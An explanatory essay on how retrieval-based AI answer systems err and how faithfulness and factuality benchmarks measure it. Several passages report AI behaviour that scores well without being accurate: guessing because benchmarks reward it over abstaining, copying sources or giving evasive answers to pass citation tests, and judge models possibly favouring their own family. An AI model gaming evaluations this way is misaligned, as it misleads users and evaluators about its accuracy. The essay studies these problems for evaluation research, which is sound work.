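# Telling confabulation from the repetition of bad sources in AI answer systems

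## How an answer system works and the ways its answers go wrong

An answer system is a product that finds documents for a question and has a language model write an answer from them, usually with links to the pages. Examples include AI Overviews, the summaries on Google's search results page; AI Mode, Google's conversational search; and any chatbot with web search switched on. Engineers call the underlying design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Google's *AI features and your website*, a guide for site owners, presents AI Overviews as a quick way to get the gist of a complicated question and a starting point for exploring links.

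These systems sometimes give false answers, and the answer alone rarely shows why. The model may have made the statement up, garbled a correct page, or accurately copied an incorrect one. The cause affects which fix will work. Correcting a bad page stops the model from copying the error but doesn't make it invent less, and a model that does invent less may still copy bad pages.

Suppose Castle Bridge, in the imaginary town of Elmford, opened in 1931. The county council had approved it in 1928. A user asks an answer system when the bridge opened.

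### From question to answer

The system usually rewrites the question before it searches. Google calls its version query fan-out. According to Search Engine Journal, Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, explained on a podcast that AI Overviews and AI Mode split a complex question into sub-queries, retrieve results for each in parallel and combine them into one answer. If a system treated the bridge question this way, the sub-queries might be "Castle Bridge Elmford history", "Castle Bridge opening date" and "Castle Bridge council approval". The query about the opening date omits the town, and the one about approval will bring in pages about 1928. Both make a false answer more likely, although the system has not yet stated anything false. *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related weakness, which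 is that an ambiguous question, or one with no time reference, can bring back outdated pages.

Next the system searches an index, ranks what it finds and keeps the top results. A page can rank well without containing the user's words. Google tells site owners that its systems can recognise a relevant page even when its main content does not exactly match the query. This helps a user who types "river crossing", but it may also let in a page about a different Castle Bridge, in Stanmouth. A relevant page can also be wrong, since a page that misdates the opening to 1913 is as relevant to a question about the opening date as a page with the correct date.

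Pages are long, so the system picks passages from them. This can remove words needed to make a passage clear. For example, the system may keep the sentence about the council's approval but drop the next one, about the opening, or it may pick a table row without the heading that named the town. Some of the methods that Zhao and colleagues survey also have a model condense the retrieved pages before the answering model receives them. The condensing model can then introduce an error that the answering model will repeat accurately. The text that the answering model finally receives is the retrieved context. It may include pages that the answer never cites and leave out most of a page that the answer does cite.

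The model then writes the answer, a step Zhao and colleagues express as *A = M(q, R)*, where *q* is the question, *R* the set of references, *M* the model and *A* the answer. *A* can also draw on model memory, which is what *M* retained from training, though the notation doesn't show this separately. Nothing in the procedure forces the model to take the year in its answer from the passages. An instruction in the prompt can make it more likely to do so but can't guarantee it.

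A model can add citations as it writes, or a separate program can search for matching pages once the draft exists. Either method can cite a page that is on the right topic but does not contain the fact. Some systems also use a checker, which compares the draft with the references and edits any claims they do not support. The checker would probably catch an invented year, but if its only reference is the page that gives 1913, it may change a correct 1931 to 1913.

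### What each date would mean

Suppose the system answers 1913 because a local history page swapped two digits. The writing step worked as its designers intended, and the answer is a faithful repetition, which is a false claim that accurately reports a source.

If the answer is 1928, the page was right and the system mistook the year of approval for the year of opening. This is a misreading, a false claim that distorts something in a source. If the answer is 1941 and no page available to the system contains that year, the answer is a confabulation.

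The system might also answer 1931 from model memory and cite a page that covers the bridge's weight limit but gives no date. The year is right, but the user can't confirm it from the link.

The other Castle Bridge, in Stanmouth, is a harder case. A page correctly reports that it opened in 1898, but the system wrongly gives that date for the bridge in Elmford. This counts as a misreading, of the same kind as mixing up two companies, although the error began in retrieval. A hurried checker could easily miss it, because the words "Castle Bridge opened in 1898" are on the page. But a source supports a claim only if, on a fair reading, it makes the same statement about the same thing. If the page never names the town, even a careful reader may be unable to tell which bridge it means.

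So whether a claim has support and whether it is true are two questions, and all four combinations of answers occur:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 1931, citing a page that gives 1931 | 1913, citing a page that gives 1913 |
| Unsupported | 1931 from memory, citing a page with no date | 1928, 1941 or 1898 |

Researchers call agreement with the sources faithfulness, whatever the truth of those sources, and agreement with the facts factuality. Neither is enough to find the cause of an error. Imagine four systems that each answer a hundred questions about dates. Each gives ninety answers that are true and supported, and ten with a flaw:

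| The ten flawed answers | Factuality | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from wrong pages | 90% | 100% |
| Misread from right pages | 90% | 90% |
| Invented | 90% | 90% |
| Right, but from memory and with no support | 100% | 90% |

The factuality score treats copied, misread and invented falsehoods as equally wrong. The faithfulness score gives full marks to a system that copies falsehoods from its sources, and it cannot distinguish an invented date from a true one that lacks a proper citation. Even together, the two scores cannot separate misreading from invention, so someone has to open the sources and look for the passage the model garbled. If the page with 1913 was in the retrieved context but the answer cites a different page, a checker who opens only the cited page will mistake repetition for invention.

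### The words "hallucination" and "confabulation"

The usual word for all of this is "hallucination", but its meaning has changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text, whether or not the translation was factually true.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, defined hallucination more exactly for summaries. They had annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and mark every span that the article did not support. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article. For example, one article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Sadiq Khan, and a system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan".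 An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the article, as when another system called the candidate Nigel Goldsmith.

Additions can be true, however. A third system put the election in 2016, which was correct but not stated in the article. Maynez and colleagues called this a factual hallucination and thought it acceptable if it made a better summary. Such cases were rare, as over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false. The best of the four systems in the human evaluation produced faithful summaries 26.9% of the time, and another 7.8% were unfaithful but true. Those models are long obsolete, but the figure for human writers is still relevant. By the same standard, 76.9% of the summaries written by the BBC's own journalists contained a hallucination, because the journalists drew on what they knew.

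In the bridge example, 1928 is intrinsic, 1941 is extrinsic and false, and 1931, when given from memory, is extrinsic and true. 1913 fits neither category. Maynez and colleagues checked whether a summary was true only if they had already judged it unfaithful to its article, so a summary that copied the article's mistake would have passed.

As models began answering questions without being given a document, "hallucination" came to include untrue statements. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, now sorts hallucinations into a factuality type and a faithfulness type. The same answer can fail one standard and pass the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Researchers in summarization and in open question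 answering might disagree about that reply, with only the former calling it a hallucination.

Their remedy is to make the standard explicit. An evaluator states a reference world *W* and a policy *P* for settling conflicts between sources, which together make each claim true, false or unknown. An answer hallucinates, relative to *W* and *P*, if at least one of its claims is false. If the retrieved pages are the reference and override all other sources, and the only date in them is 1913, then 1913 is true and 1931 is a hallucination. If the county's records are the reference instead, 1931 is true and 1913 is a hallucination. If the retrieved pages are the reference but give no date, 1941 is unknown and so doesn't count as a hallucination. I find nothing wrong with the scheme as a way of classifying claims, but in their worked example for retrieval, Liu and colleagues stipulate that the retrieved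 documents are factually correct, which excludes answers that faithfully repeat a false source.

Public debate uses the word "hallucination" even more loosely. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) opens with an AI Overview that presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. The paper calls this a hallucination, but the system didn't invent the story. It misread a joke on its source page as a factual report.

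The term "confabulation" comes from psychiatry. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a patient with memory impairments, who says he has been married for four months when he has been married for 30 years. He is sincere, and he fills a gap in his memory with something plausible. *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) recommends the term for language models because a hallucination is a sensory experience and these models have none.

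In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues narrow the term further, to answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Their test samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how much the meanings vary. They treat the consistent errors that a model learns from bad training data separately because, they argue, a different mechanism produces them. They also withheld the reference passages from the models, because with the passages the models were too accurate for confabulations to be worth studying.

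An answer system has passages to check, so it is better to test whether a false claim appears in them than whether it is arbitrary. A confabulation here is a false claim that appears in no source available to the system. This definition can disagree with one based on arbitrariness. A model that gives the false date 1941 ten times out of ten passes the test of Farquhar and colleagues, even though no page contains that date. If a model wavers between 1913 and 1931 because two retrieved pages conflict, its answers look arbitrary, but it is copying a page each time. A false date that the model learned from a bad page in training counts here as a confabulation if no retrieved page repeats it, even though it originally came from a bad source.

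Counting only false answers as confabulation is also a choice. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, a paper on the philosophy of memory, argues against it because the same process can produce true or false memories. A model may well produce the correct date, 1931, from memory in the same way it produces 1941, but only 1941 misinforms the user about the bridge.

### Why a model invents

Invention does not require bad training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show this for pretraining, the stage at which a model learns the distribution of a large body of text. They assume that every training text is correct and derive errors anyway. The proof goes through an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do this sorting, by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. If it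 sorts badly, it must also generate badly:

error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here |*V*|/|*E*| is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors, which is tiny for dates. The term *δ* measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small.

A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not learned it cannot work it out. The opening year of a minor bridge is a similar kind of fact. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kalai and colleagues list the copying of errors from training text separately,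 as "garbage in, garbage out".

Later training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, but the usual tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give zero points for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. They propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. At *t* = 0.9, an error loses nine points, and the same guess loses eight on average. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) favours answering with a hedge that matches the model's internal uncertainty, as an alternative to answering outright or abstaining.

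Whether a model could ever stop inventing answers depends partly on what counts as an error. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) describes a proof that every computable model must fail on some questions. The proof allows exactly one correct output per question, so it counts "I don't know" as a failure. Kalai and colleagues don't count it as an error, and point out that a program that answered questions from a fixed list and said "I don't know" to all others would never hallucinate.

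Their analysis also applies to models that search. If a retrieved passage gives the year, 1931, the model has the fact it was missing. If the passages cover only the bridge's paint and weight limit, the model still lacks the year, just as it lacked the birthday, but its guess may now appear beside a link.

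## The view that an answer should be judged against its sources

A link lets the reader check a claim against its source. Someone who reads that Castle Bridge opened in 1941 can open the cited page, find no such date and discard the claim. Some researchers hold that an answer should be judged by how closely it matches its sources, and that the accuracy of the sources should be tested separately.

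Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, call this property verifiability, a word they borrow from Wikipedia, where every statement needs a source that fully supports it. They argue that it is hard to judge whether any but the simplest claims are true, whereas a reader who can see the source can decide whether to trust it. The year a bridge opened is a simple claim, but an evaluator who marked answers about whether a tax cut raised growth as true or false would largely be recording which economists the evaluator believed. The same evaluator could say with some confidence whether an answer reports a particular economist's paper correctly.

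The view also suits the way an answer system divides the work, since the model that writes the answer usually does not choose its passages. If the local history page gives 1913, the model can report that date accurately or inaccurately, but it has no archive to check it against. Similarly, a manager would blame an assistant more readily for misquoting a report than for repeating a mistake already in it. The method is also practical because the evaluator needs only the answer and its sources. It therefore works where nobody has compiled the correct answers, such as for a company's internal accounts or this morning's news.

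### The "according to" test

Liu, Zhang and Liang took their test of support from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which defines when a statement is "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. A statement *s* is attributable to the passages *P* that the system gives as its source if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The system has to supply *P* itself, so a statement supported only by some other page is not attributable.

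Many statements are unclear out of context, so the rater first works out what the system meant. In one example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The rater reads this as "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released" and checks that sentence against the source, a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's birth as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The paragraph doesn't state his age, but a reader can work it out from the dates, so Rashkin and colleagues count the reply as attributable.

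In Rashkin and colleagues' experiments, raters first read the answer without its source and said whether they could understand it. The source was hidden because a rater who has already read it tends to fill the gaps in a vague answer. Raters then saw the source and judged whether it supported everything in the answer. This second judgement is strict, so if the source says that the New York subway opened in 1904 and the answer says "late 1904", the answer fails. Under the guidelines, raters also ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy, which is to be "evaluated in a separate task".

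Rashkin and colleagues checked whether the test could detect a lack of grounding by comparing two versions of a small model, only one of which was given the relevant document. Among the answers that raters understood, 87.9% were attributable for the version with the document and 25.2% for the version without it. A working test should produce such a drop. But a quarter of the second version's intelligible answers agreed with a document it had not been given, so agreement between a claim and a page does not establish that the claim came from the page.

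### From the test to a score

To score a whole system, an evaluator splits each answer into claims, matches each claim to its sources, decides whether the sources support it and adds up the results. Gao, Yen and colleagues automated this procedure in a benchmark called ALCE (*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, 2023).

Like Liu, Zhang and Liang, they split answers at sentence boundaries because there is no agreed definition of a single claim. This makes the score easy to reproduce but coarse. If a sentence gives a bridge's opening year and its weight limit, but the source contains only the year, the whole sentence counts as unsupported.

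For the matching, Gao and colleagues cut their document collection into 100-word passages, which a person can check quickly. Commercial systems at the time cited entire web pages, so anyone checking a citation had to find the relevant sentence first.

Either a person or a program can decide whether the sources support a statement. A program usually tests for textual entailment, which holds when someone who accepted one text, the premise, would conclude that another, the hypothesis, is true. Gao and colleagues join all the passages cited for a statement into one premise, use the statement as the hypothesis, and give both to a model called TRUE, which returns 1 for entailment and 0 otherwise. More recent benchmarks often use a judge model, a general language model with written instructions for deciding whether a claim has support.

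The results then give two scores. Citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. A system that cited the entire web after every sentence would have high recall and very low precision.

Suppose an answer about Castle Bridge contains five statements and six citations:

| Statement | Cited page | Does the page back the statement? |
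|---|---|---|
| Castle Bridge opened in 1931. | Local history page | Yes |
| (the same statement) | Page about the bridge's paint | No |
| The county council approved it in 1928. | Council minutes | Yes |
| It has a weight limit of ten tonnes. | Highways notice | Yes |
| It crosses the river below the castle. | Town guide | Yes |
| A local engineer designed it. | Tourist leaflet | No |

Four of the five statements have full backing, so recall is 4/5, or 0.80. Four of the six citations are good, so precision is 4/6, or 0.67.

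Suppose the local history page gives 1913 because two digits were swapped, and the system copies it. The first statement is false, but the page still backs it, so recall stays at 0.80 and precision at 0.67. If the system instead wrote the correct year from model memory and cited the same page, the page would no longer back the first statement. The answer would then score lower despite having the right date, with recall falling to 3/5, or 0.60, and precision to 3/6, or 0.50.

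Gao and colleagues say they prioritize citation recall because it "entails a well-supported and truthful answer". An answer with high citation recall is well supported by definition, but whether it is truthful depends on the documents being right. That is a fairly safe assumption for two of their three question sets, which draw on Wikipedia, and a weaker one for the third, which draws on a filtered crawl of the web.

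### What the first measurements found

Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 questions to each of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat in February and March 2023. The questions ranged from old Google searches to essay topics from the entrance examination of All Souls College, Oxford. Human annotators found that citations fully supported 51.5% of statements on average, and that 74.5% of citations supported their statement. The share of fully supported statements ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for perplexity.ai.

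Those figures are out of date, but another of their findings still matters to anyone who uses such scores. The annotators also rated how helpful each answer seemed, and across the four systems helpfulness fell as precision rose (*r* = −0.96). Four systems are very few for a correlation, but Liu, Zhang and Liang also found that the more precise systems tended to copy or closely paraphrase the pages they cited, which could explain it. Asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer was largely irrelevant.

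Copying a source is a reliable way to score well. Rashkin and colleagues found that when a program only extracted sentences from a news article, 99.4% of its intelligible summaries were attributable to the article, compared with 87.2% for a program that wrote its own sentences. Gao and colleagues point out that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by returning the top search result word for word and citing it. ALCE therefore also scores fluency and correctness.

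The correctness score also shows that answers can become better supported by their sources without becoming more correct. When ChatGPT answered one set of ambiguous questions from five passages, its citation recall was 73.6%. Gao and colleagues then had it write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best citation recall. Recall rose to 84.8%, as expected, since they selected answers by that score. The share of known correct short answers that the responses contained went from 40.4% to 40.2%.

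Later researchers have mostly built their own tests. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) lists nine studies that reused the ALCE benchmark and only one other benchmark used more than once. This makes it hard to tell from published scores how much cited answers have improved since 2023.

### Current benchmarks

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, supplies the source, so the model doesn't have to search for it. Each task consists of a document, a request and an instruction to answer from the document alone. The documents come from fields such as finance, medicine and law, and are up to 32,000 tokens (words and word fragments) long.

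*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, read each response. A judge passes the response only if the document or the request supports every claim that needs support, and the score averages the two judges' results. The judges also disqualify evasive responses, because vagueness is another easy way to stay faithful. For example, if a user asks why revenue fell in the third quarter, a system could reply that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. No document would contradict that reply, but it would not tell the user why revenue fell.

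In December 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score, 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9%, GPT-5 with 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% and OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. In March 2026 the newsletter writer Doroshenko reported that GPT-5.2 had taken the lead with 76.17%. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

Gemini 3 Pro did far better than its predecessor at answering from memory (76.4% against 63.2%) and with a search tool (83.8% against 63.9%), but scored five points lower on grounding. This supports the case for a separate test of fidelity, since a model can evidently get better at finding correct answers without getting better at keeping to a document.

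A score of 74% is a share of responses, and one unsupported claim is enough to fail a response. It does not mean that a quarter of the claims lack support. If a response contains ten claims, and each independently has a 97% chance of being supported, all ten will be supported about 74% of the time. The score is not comparable to the 51.5% from 2023, which was a share of sentences.

Vectara, a company that sells software for retrieval-augmented generation, runs another long-standing leaderboard. In its original method, a model summarises a set of unpublished articles, and a detection program scores each summary from 0 to 1, with anything below 0.5 counted as a hallucination. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues report that they developed a second method, FaithJudge, because current detectors have limitations. FaithJudge guides a judge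 model with human-annotated examples.

The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.94% for GPT-4.1 on the FaithJudge leaderboard. On FACTS Grounding, the same two models failed on 30.1% and 54.4% of responses. Both benchmarks measure faithfulness, but they use different documents, tasks and judges, and FACTS also fails evasive answers. A claim that a model is "94% faithful" therefore means little without the name of the test.

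### Judgements that people find hard

Some of the variation comes from different rules about what needs a source. Liu, Zhang and Liang required a citation for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. The FACTS judges accept claims that need no grounding, but must decide which claims those are. An uncited remark that Castle Bridge spans water would fail under the first rule and probably pass under the second.

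Much competent human writing also fails a strict rule. Rashkin and colleagues applied their test to the highlights that journalists had written for CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, and found that only 54.1% of the intelligible ones were attributable to the article. In one, the journalist wrote that Blackpool were bottom of their football division, which the article did not mention, perhaps assuming that readers of the sports pages already knew.

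It is harder to set rules for inference. Rashkin and colleagues give an example in which raters' background knowledge could affect the verdict. A source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the answer says that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but to accept the answer, a rater must know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times refer to the cinema versions.

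Names caused most of the disagreements about attribution between the trained raters and two expert co-authors on conversational answers. One question was about John Mayer, but the source sentence that answered it said only "Mayer". The raters accepted the answer and the experts did not. This is the same problem as the two Castle Bridges. A rater who fills in the missing name is usually right, but will occasionally approve a fact about something else.

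When a source supports only part of an answer, evaluators must decide how much credit to give. In an example from the AIS guidelines, an answer says that six basketball players each won the All-Star most valuable player award four times, but its source gives four wins to only two of them and three wins to each of the others. The whole answer fails under AIS. Liu, Zhang and Liang let annotators label a citation as giving partial support, but such a citation counts toward the precision score only if the statement's citations fully support it together and none does so alone. In their example, a sentence about two benefits of cycling cites one page for heart health and another for cholesterol. Each page supports half of the sentence, so both citations count.

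The opposite problem arises when the sources support each part of an answer but not the combination. A summary can describe two events from an article correctly but put them in the wrong order. Rashkin and colleagues had raters judge whole summaries because someone who checked one sentence at a time could miss such an error.

Citation recall also counts an invented detail and a misread one as one unsupported statement each. Zhao and colleagues distinguish the two, calling the first "unverifiability" and the second "context inconsistency".

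### How well judge models agree with people

People do not agree perfectly either. When Liu, Zhang and Liang had three annotators label the same 250 responses, pairs of annotators agreed more than 82% of the time on every kind of judgement. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, pairs of raters agreed on attribution 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the task. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.69 and 0.79. The raters agreed with the experts less often, 78% of the time for conversational answers and 86% for summaries.

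Judge models do worse on long documents. Cheng and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 320 responses. The percentages they report imply that people accepted 252 of the responses and rejected 68, and that the judges performed as follows:

| Judge | Bad responses caught, of 68 | Good responses rejected, of 252 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (current) | 33 | 42 | 75.9% |
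| GPT-5 (current) | 46 | 69 | 71.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | 10 | 3 | 80.9% |
| Passing everything | 0 | 0 | 78.8% |

Simple agreement with people is a misleading measure here. A program that passed every response would agree with people more often than either current judge, but it would catch no bad responses. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of three judges in the first version of the benchmark, had the highest agreement in the comparison but missed 58 of the 68 bad responses. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on good and bad responses. The best judge scored 65.3 out of 100.

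The two current judges also differ from each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 245 of the 320 responses (77%) and GPT-5 passed 205 (64%), so they disagreed on at least 40. The human figure is 79%. This difference matters more when the score is read as a rate of faithful answers than when it is used to rank models, because the same two judges score every model.

Disagreement between an AI judge and human raters matters most for a single answer. People had accepted 69 (60%) of the 115 responses that GPT-5 rejected. Some of those rejections may have been right, since the experts who worked with Rashkin and colleagues were stricter than the ordinary raters, and a judge that does not tire over 32,000 tokens may notice things that a person misses. Even so, a rejection from such a judge is a reason to check the source, but only weak evidence that the system made something up.

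A judge model may also give higher marks to models from its own family, so Google DeepMind (2024) chose judges from different companies for the first version of FACTS Grounding. The second version has no judge from Anthropic, and Google and OpenAI models had the four highest grounding scores in December 2025. But OpenAI's o3 and o4 mini scored only 36.2% and 29.3% with an OpenAI judge on the panel, so family bias can't explain much of the ranking.

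On narrower tasks, judges can do much better. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) asked models about the researcher's own life, and the best judge models identified known errors in the replies with an F1 score of 0.93. Checking facts about one person's career is far easier than checking every claim in a long response against a legal or financial document.

### Whether source quality can be a separate score

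The main objection to this view is that it rewards an answer for faithfully repeating a source's errors, and better judges would not fix that. A reader who follows the link from the false opening date will find 1913 on the page and may become more confident in the mistake, even though the chief attraction of the view was that readers could check answers. Liu, Zhang and Liang also concede that users may not check at all. Their paid annotators took about four minutes to assess each response that had citations, which is a long time for someone who wanted a quick answer.

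Supporters of this view reply that they never meant the score to be used alone. Rashkin and colleagues call verification against a known source "necessary but not sufficient" for the quality of generated text, and propose to measure the quality of the source separately. Separate measurements also help engineers decide what to fix. If a system reports its pages accurately 98% of the time, but a tenth of what it takes from them is false, its makers should work on the search component. They could not tell this from a single score for truth.

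The argument for judging an answer against its sources is convincing for a model that is given a document, as in FACTS Grounding. It is less convincing for a complete answer system, because the maker also built or chose the search that found the page. An accurate summary is a fair defence of the writing step, but a poor one of the whole product unless the maker also publishes a score for the sources.

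Such a score is difficult to design. A rating for each website would not catch the error about the bridge, because a local history site can be right about nearly everything and still swap two digits on one page. To catch it, an evaluator has to compare that date with the county's records. This means fact-checking the source, although judging answers against their sources was supposed to avoid fact-checking. Checking the opening year of a bridge is easy enough that there is little reason to skip it. For the effect of a tax cut, an evaluator may only be able to confirm that the answer names a serious paper and reports it correctly, and the case for judging by sources is strongest there.

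## The view that an answer should be judged against the facts

If someone asks when Castle Bridge opened and the system wrongly answers 1913, the answer misleads that person just as much when it comes from a web page as when the model made it up. On this view, an evaluator should compare the answer with the facts and mark a false answer wrong even if it matches a source.

The view also rests on who chose the source. A manager who hands an assistant a report has chosen it, but when a person types a question into an answer system, the system itself judges which pages to rely on. In *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, makes this complaint about chatbots that search the web. It regards telling facts from falsehoods as one of a chatbot's most basic tasks, and argues that chatbots fail at it because they "treat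 unreliable sources as credible".

### Short questions with a known answer

To mark answers as true or false, the evaluator has to know the truth beforehand. The easiest way is to ask only questions with one short, settled answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) does this with SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). One person wrote each question and its answer, with a link to a supporting page. A second person answered it independently, and the question stayed in only if the two answers agreed. The researchers also dropped any question that all four OpenAI models they tried got right, so the set is deliberately hard, and a score on it does not estimate how often a model is wrong in ordinary use.

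A judge model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. A response that contradicts the reference is incorrect even if it hedges. Two rates follow, the share of all questions answered correctly (*C*) and the share correct among those attempted (*A*), and the headline score is their harmonic mean:

F-score = 2*CA* / (*C* + *A*)

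Wei and colleagues point out that a model that gets fewer than half the questions right can raise its F-score by guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure. To close this loophole, they suggest instead deducting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer, much as Kalai and colleagues later did with their confidence threshold.

The reference answers contain errors too. When a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, the judge model marked 56 of the answers wrong. The judge model was mistaken in 15 cases and the person in 13, including six where the answer contradicted the source the person had cited. The other 28 exposed faults in the benchmark. For example, History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. From these 28 cases, Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty. That hardly mattered in 2024, when the best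 models got about 40% of the questions right, but if a system gets 95% right, more than half of its apparent mistakes could be due to faults in the benchmark.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, a corrected version from Google, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates (119 of the original questions were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities), dropped questions on which sources conflicted and corrected what they could. They also gave many numerical answers a tolerance. The reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282, and a response of 8,333 failed under the old rule but passes under the new one.

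In their results, the ranking of models also depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55.3% of the questions right and 43.6% wrong. Claude Opus 4 got 19.2% right and 16.3% wrong, and did not attempt the rest. Gemini's F-score was nearly twice as high, at 55.6 against 28.3. But if a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses more than about 1.3, Claude scores higher.

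Those models answered from memory. With search and other tools, scores on SimpleQA Verified become nearly perfect, so Haas and colleagues recommend the benchmark only for testing model memory. Nearly perfect scores leave little room to compare answer systems, and these systems usually have to write more than a name or a date.

### Long answers, claim by claim

A long answer can mix true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole of it is crude. In 2023 Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced FActScore, which splits a generated biography into short claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. If an answer makes *n* claims and the reference supports *t* of them, then:

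share of true claims = *t* / *n*

The earlier answer about Castle Bridge made five statements, which can be checked against the county's records. If the records confirm all five, including the one about the local engineer that its cited leaflet did not support, the answer scores 5/5, or 1.00. The score falls to 4/5, or 0.80, if the system either copies 1913 from the local history page or invents 1941.

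Each claim counts equally, so the date the user asked for matters no more than the weight limit. A system can also raise its score by padding its answer. Adding five safe claims, such as that Elmford has a river, would raise the score of the answer with the wrong date from 0.80 to 0.90.

LongFact, a benchmark from 2024, adds a measure of how much information the answer gives. The evaluator chooses *K*, the number of true claims a reader would want, divides *t* by *K* (capping the result at 1), and takes the harmonic mean of that and *t*/*n*. If *K* is 8, the five-claim answer with the wrong date scores 0.62, and "Castle Bridge opened in 1931" scores 0.22. These scores are reasonable for a request to describe the bridge in detail, like the requests in LongFact, but not for a question that asks only for the year.

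LongFact's checker also replaced Wikipedia with Google searches, which cover far more subjects. VeriScore, from the same year, also searches, but leaves out statements that nobody could verify, such as advice. But a checker that searches may find the same bad page as the answer system and mark 1913 as true.

A truth score measures agreement with a reference that the evaluator trusts. The evaluator therefore chooses the source used to judge an answer, whereas under the previous view the system chooses it. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, limit the memory questions in the FACTS Leaderboard to stable facts that Wikipedia explicitly supports.

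Checking answers for factual errors without a reference works badly. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, trained a model to detect eleven kinds of hallucination. On their own test set, it separated flawed outputs from sound ones 89.1% of the time, but its F1 scores for two kinds of factual error were only 35.9 and 26.9 out of 100, because it often classified them as sound. Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of background knowledge. In one example, an answer lists TF-IDF, a formula for weighting words, as a pre-trained language model. The question doesn't contain enough information to detect the mistake, so the checker needs information about TF-IDF from elsewhere.

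### Testing with known falsehoods

Another method starts from claims that the evaluator already knows to be false. In each round of NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten false claims that are spreading online and put each one to every chatbot in three ways. If the claim were that Castle Bridge had collapsed, the neutral prompt might ask whether it had, the leading prompt might ask why it had, and the "malign actor" prompt might ask for a news report about the disaster. The analysts sort the 30 responses from each chatbot as follows:

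| Category | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Debunk | Refutes the claim or identifies it as misinformation |
| Non-response | Declines to answer, or says it cannot judge |
| Misinformation | Repeats the claim, with or without a note of caution |

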